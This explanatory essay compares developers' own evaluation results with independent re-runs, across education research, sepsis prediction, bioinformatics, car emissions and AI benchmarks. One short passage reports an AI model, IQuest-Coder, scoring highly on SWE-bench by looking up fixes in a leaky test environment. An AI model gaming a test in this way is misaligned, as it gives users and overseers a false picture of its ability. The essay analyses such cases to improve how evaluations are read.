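Low-achieving American schools that want federal improvement money have to choose teaching programmes with good evidence behind them, so a favourable evaluation is valuable to a programme's developer. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of education research, to compare evaluations that developers had run or paid for with evaluations by independent researchers. Within the same programme, and after allowing for other differences between the studies, the developers' evaluations found effects 1.7 times as large on average.

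Their summary gives this ratio but not the two averages behind it. Whatever the averages were, matching the independent result would mean cutting a developer's figure by about 41%. Oostrom's data support a smaller cut, a little under a third, for antidepressants and antipsychotics. As in the matched drug trials, better products can explain little of the gap between developers' results and independent ones.

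Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. A government or foundation that funds an independent evaluation expects a report whatever the outcome, whereas a developer can keep a bad result to itself. Wolf told The Hechinger Report, in *The dark side of education research*, that there was probably some fraud but not "across the board". Wolf said that developers believe in their products and want a study that shows those products at their best.

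The choice of test can also favour the developer. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) summarises a study by Cheung and Slavin of 645 evaluations of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent tests. If a reading course teaches fifty unusual words and the final test asks about them, its pupils will outscore a class that never saw the words, even if they read no better than before.

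Cheung and Slavin found a similar doubling in small trials compared with large ones, and in published reports compared with unpublished ones. These features often occur together, so multiplying the corrections would be wrong. Wolf's 1.7 is the better figure for the effect of who ran the study.

### Which patients and which predictions count

Epic Systems sells the medical-record software that more than half of US hospitals use. The software includes a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

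Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so Epic's figures implied an advantage over guessing of 0.26 to 0.33. The model's advantage in the Michigan test was 0.13, at most half of what Epic had reported.

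Most of the gap seems to come from how each side defined sepsis and dated its onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition, but thought the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

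Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and changed only which of the model's predictions they counted:

- With every prediction up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87.
- With only the predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
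- With only those made before any sign that doctors had begun to test for or treat sepsis, it was 0.47.

An order for antibiotics or a blood culture usually means a doctor already suspects an infection. A model can score well by using these orders, but its warning then comes too late to help. Early predictions are also based on less data, which may explain part of the fall.

Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying that the researchers had tested a "hypothetical" set-up, chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The choice of threshold doesn't explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC takes every possible threshold into account. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but caused the model to miss even more cases. The objection about tuning is fairer,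 though it also means that Epic's published figures were a poor guide for any hospital that used the model without tuning it.

Epic then replaced the model. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had started work on the new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems.

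| Version and place of the outside test | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by outsiders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |

A reader who had applied the old discount to version 2 would have badly underrated it. The wide range for version 1 suggests that the choice of hospital can matter as much as who runs the test. Version 2 did better at hospitals where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients. A vendor could therefore honestly report a high AUC by testing at hospitals with easier cases. There is no evidence that Epic chose its test sites for this reason.

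The agreement on version 2 is less reassuring than it looks, because the outsiders adopted some of Epic's rules. On the company's advice, they ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet. This excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

They also judged each patient mainly by the highest score the model gave before sepsis began. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar rule with one that judges predictions hour by hour. Across 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, switching to the hourly rule lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.62 and raised the number of false alerts per true alert from 6 to 24. The 0.62 may be unusually low because the study tested a version without local training. Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop,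 to between 0.75 and 0.85, when they scored individual predictions of sepsis within 12 hours. Still, an outsider who copies a developer's scoring rules can confirm the developer's number without learning whether the product is useful.

### Unequal effort on rival methods

People who invent a method for analysing data usually introduce it in a paper that compares it with older methods. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, checked how well these comparisons hold up. They studied methods for cleaning data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 points, and looked for pairs of methods compared first by the newer method's inventors and later by people with no stake in either.

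They found 19 such pairs, and the inventors ranked the new method above the old one in 18 of them (94.7%). In 77 later comparisons by neutral researchers, the new method won 64.3% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The risk ratio is 1.47, somewhat higher than the 1.27 that Cochrane found for favourable results in drug and device studies. A second count, which treated each test within a paper as its own comparison, gave 83.2% for inventors and 61.2% for neutral researchers, a ratio of 1.36. New methods tended to be better than old ones, but much less reliably than their inventors' papers suggested.

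Buchka and colleagues describe several ways this can happen without dishonesty. Inventors who get a terrible result from their own method will look for a bug, but they may accept one from a rival's method without checking. They know which settings suit their own method and have less practice with the others. They may also try several variants and report only the one that did best on their example data. None of this needs a commercial sponsor, since researchers who want to publish already have a motive.

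Suppose a new method and its rival each score 70 with standard settings and 75 after a week of adjustments. The inventors adjust only their own method and report 75 against 70. Both scores are correct, but the new method leads only because the rival was not adjusted. When developers put less effort into rival methods than into their own, readers should discount the reported lead rather than the new method's score.

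These percentages are rough. Buchka and colleagues meant the study as an illustration and did not search the literature systematically. The person who extracted the data knew which papers came from inventors, and the comparisons overlapped too much to allow a confidence interval. Neutral researchers may also run both methods badly, which would make the results more random and move the new method's share of wins towards 50%, so its true advantage could be larger than 64.3% suggests. No later count seems to have updated these figures.

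In some areas of computational biology, inventors offer little evidence that their tools work. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* reports that only 61 of 153 papers on tools for one common type of genetic analysis included a validation procedure, and that authors used the most reliable procedures least often.

### A fixed test and a growing gap

For years, European carmakers measured official fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory, using a set driving routine that regulators had last amended in the 1990s. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared the official figures with records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. Real emissions were 8% above the official figures for cars from 2001 and 39% above them for cars from 2017. The study came mainly from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research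 group.

The table gives their estimates for the average new car in the European Union. The on-road figures rely on a German website where drivers log their fuel use, so the gap in 2017 is slightly under 39%.

| Year | Official CO₂ (g/km) | Estimated on-road CO₂ (g/km) | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
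| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Official emissions fell by 30% over the period, but emissions on the road fell by only about 10%. If the difference between them had stayed at its 2001 level of 12 grams, the fall in the official figure would have widened the percentage gap only slightly, to about 10% in 2017.

Tietge and colleagues attribute most of the gap's growth to tuning to the test, meaning that carmakers improved their test results more than their cars' performance on the road. Laboratory tests rely on earlier measurements of how strongly air and tyres resist the car's motion. Carmakers submitted lower values than independent organisations measured, and one study estimated that this explained more than a third of the gap. Another attributed more than half of the gap to leeway in the laboratory procedure. The gap tended to jump when a company launched a redesigned model, which is hard to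 explain by changes in how people drive. Some of the gap arises because air conditioning, which most new cars now have, is off during the test.

Carmakers' incentive to lower their official figures also grew in 2009, when the European Union set mandatory emissions limits based on those figures, with penalties for companies that exceeded them. Official emissions then fell about three times as fast as before. The gap between official and real-world emissions stopped growing after 2015, perhaps because carmakers had already met that year's limit, had run out of loopholes or feared closer scrutiny after the diesel-emissions scandal.

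Starting in 2017, a new test replaced the old one. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, found that cars registered in 2018 emitted about 30% more than their official figures under the old test and about 8% more under the new one. The gap then began to widen again. Data from fuel meters built into about 8 million cars showed a gap of 18% for combustion-engine cars, including ordinary hybrids, registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. The gap in the German website's data was only about 12% for 2023, so its volunteers do not seem to have exaggerated the problem. Their data also suggest that the gap levelled off in 2024.

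Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel, had a far larger gap. It rose from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023, although the 2023 figure covers only 16% of the plug-in hybrids sold that year. The main cause is an official formula that assumes owners drive on electricity much more than they do. Regulators can correct this fault in the test, and the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) estimates that a change to the formula will reduce the gap from around 300% to about 200% in 2027.

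Independent checks may slow this kind of growth. In CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), Uwe Tietge said the gap had grown much less in the United States, where independent testing of cars on the road had long been standard. The two markets differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the checks contributed.

### The closest match to an AI benchmark score

The tests of data-analysis methods that Buchka and colleagues studied are the closest of the four cases to AI benchmark tests, especially when a developer publishes its own score beside its rivals' scores. In both cases the makers run software on a set of tasks, choose the settings and decide which results to show, and outsiders can often repeat the work later. The resemblance is weaker if an AI developer copies its rivals' published scores instead of running their models itself, because the rivals will already have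 done their best to make those scores high.

Buchka and colleagues counted only how often the new method won, so readers can't use their study, or Cochrane's frequencies, to work out how many points to take off a developer's own result.

The car evidence is a better guide to what happens when companies compete on the same benchmark for years. It also shows a limit of independent re-runs. An outsider who repeated the old laboratory test would have caught the carmakers' low values for air and tyre resistance, but a car built to do well in that test would still have done well. The rest of the gap could be found only by measuring cars on the road.

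## AI benchmark scores that outsiders have re-run

Repeating an AI benchmark costs far less than repeating a drug trial. Epoch AI systematically compared developers' published scores with its own independent results on one popular benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level knowledge. The comparison used the best model Epoch AI had tested from each of eight developers. The models came out between 2023 and 2025.

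| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch took this as a sign that systematic over-estimation is rare. But its test would probably have missed a small exaggeration, even if every developer had added two points to its score. Epoch's scores have standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a published score had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points for the gap to be significant.

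Mistral should be left out of the average because it published no GPQA score, and Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. The other seven gaps average +1.1 points with a standard error of about 1.0, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to 3.1. Six of the seven are positive, and chance alone would produce at least six about one time in sixteen. The data are therefore consistent with no inflation, but also with inflation of two or three points.

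That standard error is rough because most of it reflects the luck of which questions are in the test, and another 198 might have been easier or harder. The developers and Epoch used the same questions, so this luck affects both scores and largely cancels out of the gap. Estimating the error instead from the spread of the seven gaps, which have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, gives a standard error of 0.4 and an interval of about 0.2 to 2.1. That would point to a small but real inflation. But seven models is a small sample, and putting Mistral back would lower the average gap to 0.7 and extend the interval below zero.

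Either way, the inflation is small. Epoch's scores for the seven models on GPQA Diamond average 77%, which is 52 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The inflation of 1.1 points adds about 2% to that advantage. By contrast, Epic's sepsis model lost at least half of its claimed advantage over guessing when it was tested in Michigan.

Developers' own scores also seem to match outside re-runs for newer models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score for its V4 Pro model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the same result for another Chinese model, on GPQA and a mathematics test. These matches are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because CAISI ran the tests to check that it had set the models up correctly and would have taken a mismatch as a reason to look for its own mistake.

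A developer who exaggerates its scores is also most likely to be caught on GPQA Diamond, because anyone can run it, it needs almost no supporting software, and many organisations publish scores on it.

### A larger and rougher comparison

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a research fellowship project by Sam Donahue, finds a much larger gap in a broader comparison. It compares 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an independent tester ran the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (interval 3.51 to 6.55). The gap did not differ significantly between Chinese and American developers.

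An average gap of 5.0 points would matter, but the figure may not be reliable. Donahue drew the scores from three public databases and had a language model decide which names referred to the same model and the same benchmark. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, a check of the method found 27 problems. The serious ones included bias in which model variants were compared and rough rules for putting scores on a common scale. The same page shows a matched pair with a gap of 0.2 points and calls it typical of the average, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

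If Donahue's calculation treats the 194 pairs as independent, the interval also implies that the gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, compared with 1 point in Epoch's seven. A spread that wide suggests that many pairs compare different set-ups, such as the same model with long and short thinking times. Developers tend to publish the score from the most favourable set-up, so part of the 5.0 is probably real bias in their favour, but the figure doesn't estimate how much an honest repetition of the same test would lower the score.

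The project still adds to Epoch's comparison by covering 15 benchmarks instead of one. Scores on some of these depend much more on how the tester sets up the model, so developers' and outsiders' results can differ more without anyone misreporting them.

### When the outsider's score is too low

In drug trials, there is some reason to treat the independent result as accurate and the sponsor's as distorted. There is less reason to do so with AI benchmarks, because outsiders often have less money, time and knowledge of how to get the best out of a model than its developer has.

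Epoch AI has described sources of error in its own benchmark runs and in other people's. On GPQA Diamond, changing the wording of the instructions and the randomness of the answers produced average scores from 74% to 80% for one model, a range no wider than chance would explain. On harder tests, the largest influence on scores is the harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it remembers. Changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench software-repair benchmark, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

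Outsiders also have to reach the model through a provider's servers. Epoch found services that cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when busy. Most of these faults lower the score, because a missing answer counts as wrong. They are worst for new models, the ones for which people most want independent scores.

CAISI ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. An outside tester who did not know about it would have reported lower scores than Z.ai, and readers might have concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated.

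OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and announced that it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested the model with two harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for long tasks. Those features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense the conversation when it grows too long. With them, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

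OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, completed all six levels with the two settings enabled.

OpenAI's 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do, since customers can use the same features and the run with them cost less and scored higher. ARC Prize's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with models tested in the same way, and the organisation now publishes both. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had also passed 97%, so near-perfect scores were not limited to OpenAI's software. A reader who had cut 99.9% to 62.7% to guard against overselling would have badly underestimated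 the leading models.

Outsiders can also confirm a worthless score if they repeat a flawed test. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then noticed that the test environment apparently contained each software project's full history, including changes made after the bug was reported. The model had looked up the fixes. Anyone who re-ran the test in that environment would have got the same high score.

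### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known failed attempt to reproduce a developer's score involves FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rival models solved about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and it scored roughly 10% in Epoch's own test (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's figure would have to be discounted by about 60% to match Epoch's.

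Three differences between the tests could explain the gap:

- OpenAI may have let the model use far more computing power. ARC Prize, which tested the early o3 on a different benchmark that December, described the run as using close to the maximum resources.
- The problems were not identical, because Epoch had changed the set since December.
- The model was not identical either. OpenAI had tested a version that it never released.

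OpenAI's claim may therefore have been accurate for the system it tested, though few people outside the company could use that system. Whether the claim was inflated depends on what a reader wanted from it. Someone deciding whether to buy access to o3 should have expected 10%, but the 25% was more useful for forecasting AI progress because it showed what the company could already do when it spent enough.

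The same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist, compares OpenAI's score of 32% with Epoch's 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, but said it did not fully know the company's methods. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, later said that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users could.

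Computing power may not fully explain the gap between OpenAI's results and Epoch's. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 28% of the hardest problems, almost as high a share as it solved across the whole set. Epoch tested a version of the model with less reasoning time and found that it did much better on the easiest tier than on the two harder ones. More reasoning time could have closed that difference between tiers, but outsiders could not check this.

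Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owns them, and has access to the solutions for all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the public learned of the funding only when OpenAI announced its record.

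OpenAI's access to solutions doesn't explain the gap between 25% and 10%, though it looks bad. If OpenAI had trained o3 on them, the released model would presumably have benefited too, and Epoch's score would have been inflated along with OpenAI's. A re-run on the same questions can't detect that kind of advantage. Epoch withheld the solutions to 50 problems to check for it, because a model that had memorised answers should do noticeably worse on those. There is no evidence here that OpenAI trained on the solutions.

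The medallist's essay also questions what the scores meant. The medallist had expected a model that solved a quarter of FrontierMath to do very well at the Olympiad, where contestants write proofs. But o3-mini did worse on high-school competition problems than the medallist had in ninth grade. FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, such as a whole number, and the medallist suggests that many such problems can be solved by calculation without much originality. As with the old laboratory test for cars, even an accurate score might not predict performance on the task people cared about.

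It was right to discount the o3 score for the released model, but anyone who also concluded that AI would be slow to master hard mathematics was soon proved wrong. By July 2026 OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

### Llama 4 and the best of several tries

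A developer can also publish scores from one version of a model and release another. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had done this with Llama 4. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" its benchmark results, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026).

Epoch's comparison did not detect the fudging that Meta's former chief scientist admits to. Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap of the eight models, but at 2.8 points it is only one standard error from zero. The fudged results may have been on other benchmarks, but Meta still passed the most careful outside check available, so a clean result on one benchmark is little evidence about the rest of a company's reported scores.

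A developer can publish an inflated score without falsifying any number. Suppose it privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the versions' true level on average. If the developer releases that version and publishes its score, the score will be too high, as with selectively published drug trials. With only two versions, the expected inflation is about 1 point.

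Astra's launch is a small example of a developer reporting its best run. OpenAI's launch post said its scores were "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result from any of the model's reasoning settings. ARC Prize tested six settings with OpenAI's features switched on, and they scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, with an average of 98.3%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for the highest setting. The published post gave 99.99%, close to ARC Prize's figure for "high", a lower setting that happened to score best. The choice added about one point here, but it could add much more on a benchmark where results vary more from run to run.

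The o3 and Llama 4 cases can't supply a base rate, because both became famous for going wrong. Journalists rarely report that an outsider repeated a test and found the same score. If outsiders re-ran 1,000 scores, developers were exactly right on average, and differences in set-up produced gaps with a standard deviation of 3 points, the largest overstatement would still be about 10 points. Readers who saw only that case in the news would conclude that developers exaggerate heavily. Estimating a base rate requires counting the re-runs that found no discrepancy as well, so Epoch's table is more useful than either scandal.

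### Which benchmarks developers choose to show

The choice of benchmarks in an announcement can flatter a model even if every score is accurate. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one announcement. A few, including GPQA Diamond, were widely used.

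Baack and his co-authors conclude that developers use benchmarks mainly to tell a story about progress and market position. The counts are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it. The 139 models include some that make images, sound or video, for which a chemistry test would be pointless, and new benchmarks need time to spread. The study also covered press releases and company blogs but not the longer technical documents, where a developer may report less flattering results. The counts do show that readers usually can't compare two developers' announcements.

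The study also found that 43.9% of the highlighted benchmarks' authors had industry affiliations, while 39.0% had academic ones. For benchmarks published in 2025, the industry share was 49.3%. A company can also have a stake in a test it doesn't run, as with FrontierMath.

To find out whether a developer's choice of benchmarks makes its model look better, an outsider has to choose a set of benchmarks before seeing the results and then run all of them. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's technical report made the model look about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives some of CAISI's results.

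| Benchmark | What it tests | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | School competition mathematics | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security | 46 | 32 |

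DeepSeek's report did not include the last three benchmarks, on which the model falls behind. CAISI combined all its results on one scale, where Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro 800, meaning that Opus has about three times the odds of solving a given task. So CAISI could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA score and still disagree with the company by about six months on how advanced the model was.

PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so DeepSeek could not have reported a score on it, and it would be unfair to blame the whole difference on selective reporting. The difference may come partly from tuning to well-known tests, as with cars, or from public test questions that leaked into the model's training data. An outsider who re-ran the public test would not detect either problem.

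CAISI also gave equal weight to each of five subject areas, so three mathematics tests on which DeepSeek did very well together counted for about as much as one set of abstract puzzles on which it did badly. Other reasonable weights would give a different lag. CAISI is also an American agency judging a Chinese competitor. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, which prevents the most obvious way of favouring one side, choosing tests after seeing the scores, but doesn't rule out other ways.

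Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 when the models used similar amounts of text. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best coding model with openly available weights, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. It trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 19 on PortBench. Since it was well behind even on the public test, unseen questions can explain only part of the disagreement.

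These two cases matter more for estimating how fast AI is advancing than a difference of a point or two on GPQA. But there are only two, and both involve companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Such companies have a particular reason to report the tests on which they have already caught up.

### Scores for rival models

Announcements usually compare a new model with its competitors, and readers often remember the lead. Inventors' data-analysis methods looked better than rival methods because the inventors put more effort into their own. Developers who copy their rivals' published scores avoid this problem, but the scores they compare may come from different tests.

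*The novelty exposed* (2026) examined technical reports on 40 open-weight models. Only eight reports re-ran every competing model under the same set-up. Twenty-two took some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports. Eight included some third-party evaluation.

When Astra came out, many outlets repeated a misleading comparison between its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score used OpenAI's features while Sol's used the standard harness, and admits that TNW had printed the comparison itself. With the standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement but reduces the apparent lead from 92 points to 55.

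The scores a developer reports for its competitors can also change within hours. OpenAI published its Astra announcement on the afternoon of 3 September, withdrew it and republished it with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, while the score reported for Claude Fable 5.1, its closest competitor, went from 87.8% to 78% and, by the next day, to 83%. Astra's lead therefore went from about 10 points to about 20 and then to about 15, although neither model had changed.

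Other edits went in both directions. Astra's reported rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, and two Anthropic models gained a point or two on a medical benchmark. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, harness and run, and that the corrections were meant to give its best estimates. An engineer at Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, told Forlini that late changes were normal. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's technical document did not even give the number of questions in the test of made-up answers.

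A few points of noise can change which of two leading models ranks higher when they are three points apart, but hardly matter when one model scores 62.7% and another 7.8%. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* similarly argues that a large gap probably means the higher-scoring model is better, but that differences in method and selective reporting can outweigh a small gap.

### How few scores anyone checks

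All of this evidence comes from the small share of results that more than one party has reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It found a score from only one party for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark.

Many of the 98.2% of scores with a single report come from independent leaderboards rather than developers. Only the developer had reported 15.1% of the results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks.

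Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, 94 of 181 comparisons differed by more than 5%. This count doesn't show whose scores were higher, so it isn't evidence that developers inflated theirs. The differences are hard to resolve because details of how the tests were run are missing. For 180 combinations of model and measure that both a developer and an outsider had scored, the database held none of the basic settings for the developers' runs and 16.6% of them for the outsiders'. Some developers may have given their settings in a footnote that the database missed.

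The harness also affects scores most on agentic benchmarks, so outsiders who want to re-run those tests have the greatest need for the settings. The database had no record of the run's plan or limits for any agentic result, whoever had reported it.

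## AI developers' claims that outsiders cannot re-run

An outsider who lacks a developer's benchmark settings can still buy access to the model and run the test. But outsiders cannot test a developer's claims about a model it hasn't released, the computing power it used in training, or how much faster its staff now work. Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on such claims. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on how far AI is automating AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

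### Training loss and computing power

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released Anthropic's figures on 4 December. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, then:

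loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's charts end with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on a combined measure of ability. These results matter a great deal to forecasters, who have only the chart as evidence.

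A loss curve is better evidence than a staff poll because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own work. But loss varies with the text used to measure it, so two companies' curves are hard to compare. Loss curves also leave out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. It is unclear whether a company would want to overstate or understate its loss. Pachocki proposed that companies use loss to set limits on their own progress, and under that scheme a low loss would bring a company closer to having to stop.

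Kaplan also wrote that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing power. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Outsiders have no training records to back up their estimates.

The word "most" allows for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the figure as bad news for treaties that would restrain AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said on the social network X that the models below that threshold include some that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心 reports. Even so, a reader who accepts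 the statement in full still doesn't know how much computing power Anthropic's best model took.

### What Claude does inside Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, the source of the staff poll and the eightfold count of code, makes several other claims about Claude's work. The table lists four, with the limits Anthropic mentions.

| Claim | Evidence | Limits Anthropic mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged by May 2026 | Records attributing each merged line | Gaps in the records |
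| Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions | Verdicts by a Claude model | Changes in workload can move the rate |
| Claude made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times | A fixed test, repeated at each release | The multiple depends on how slow the code was to begin with |
| Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a safety problem; two researchers closed 23% in about a week | A published experiment | People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models |

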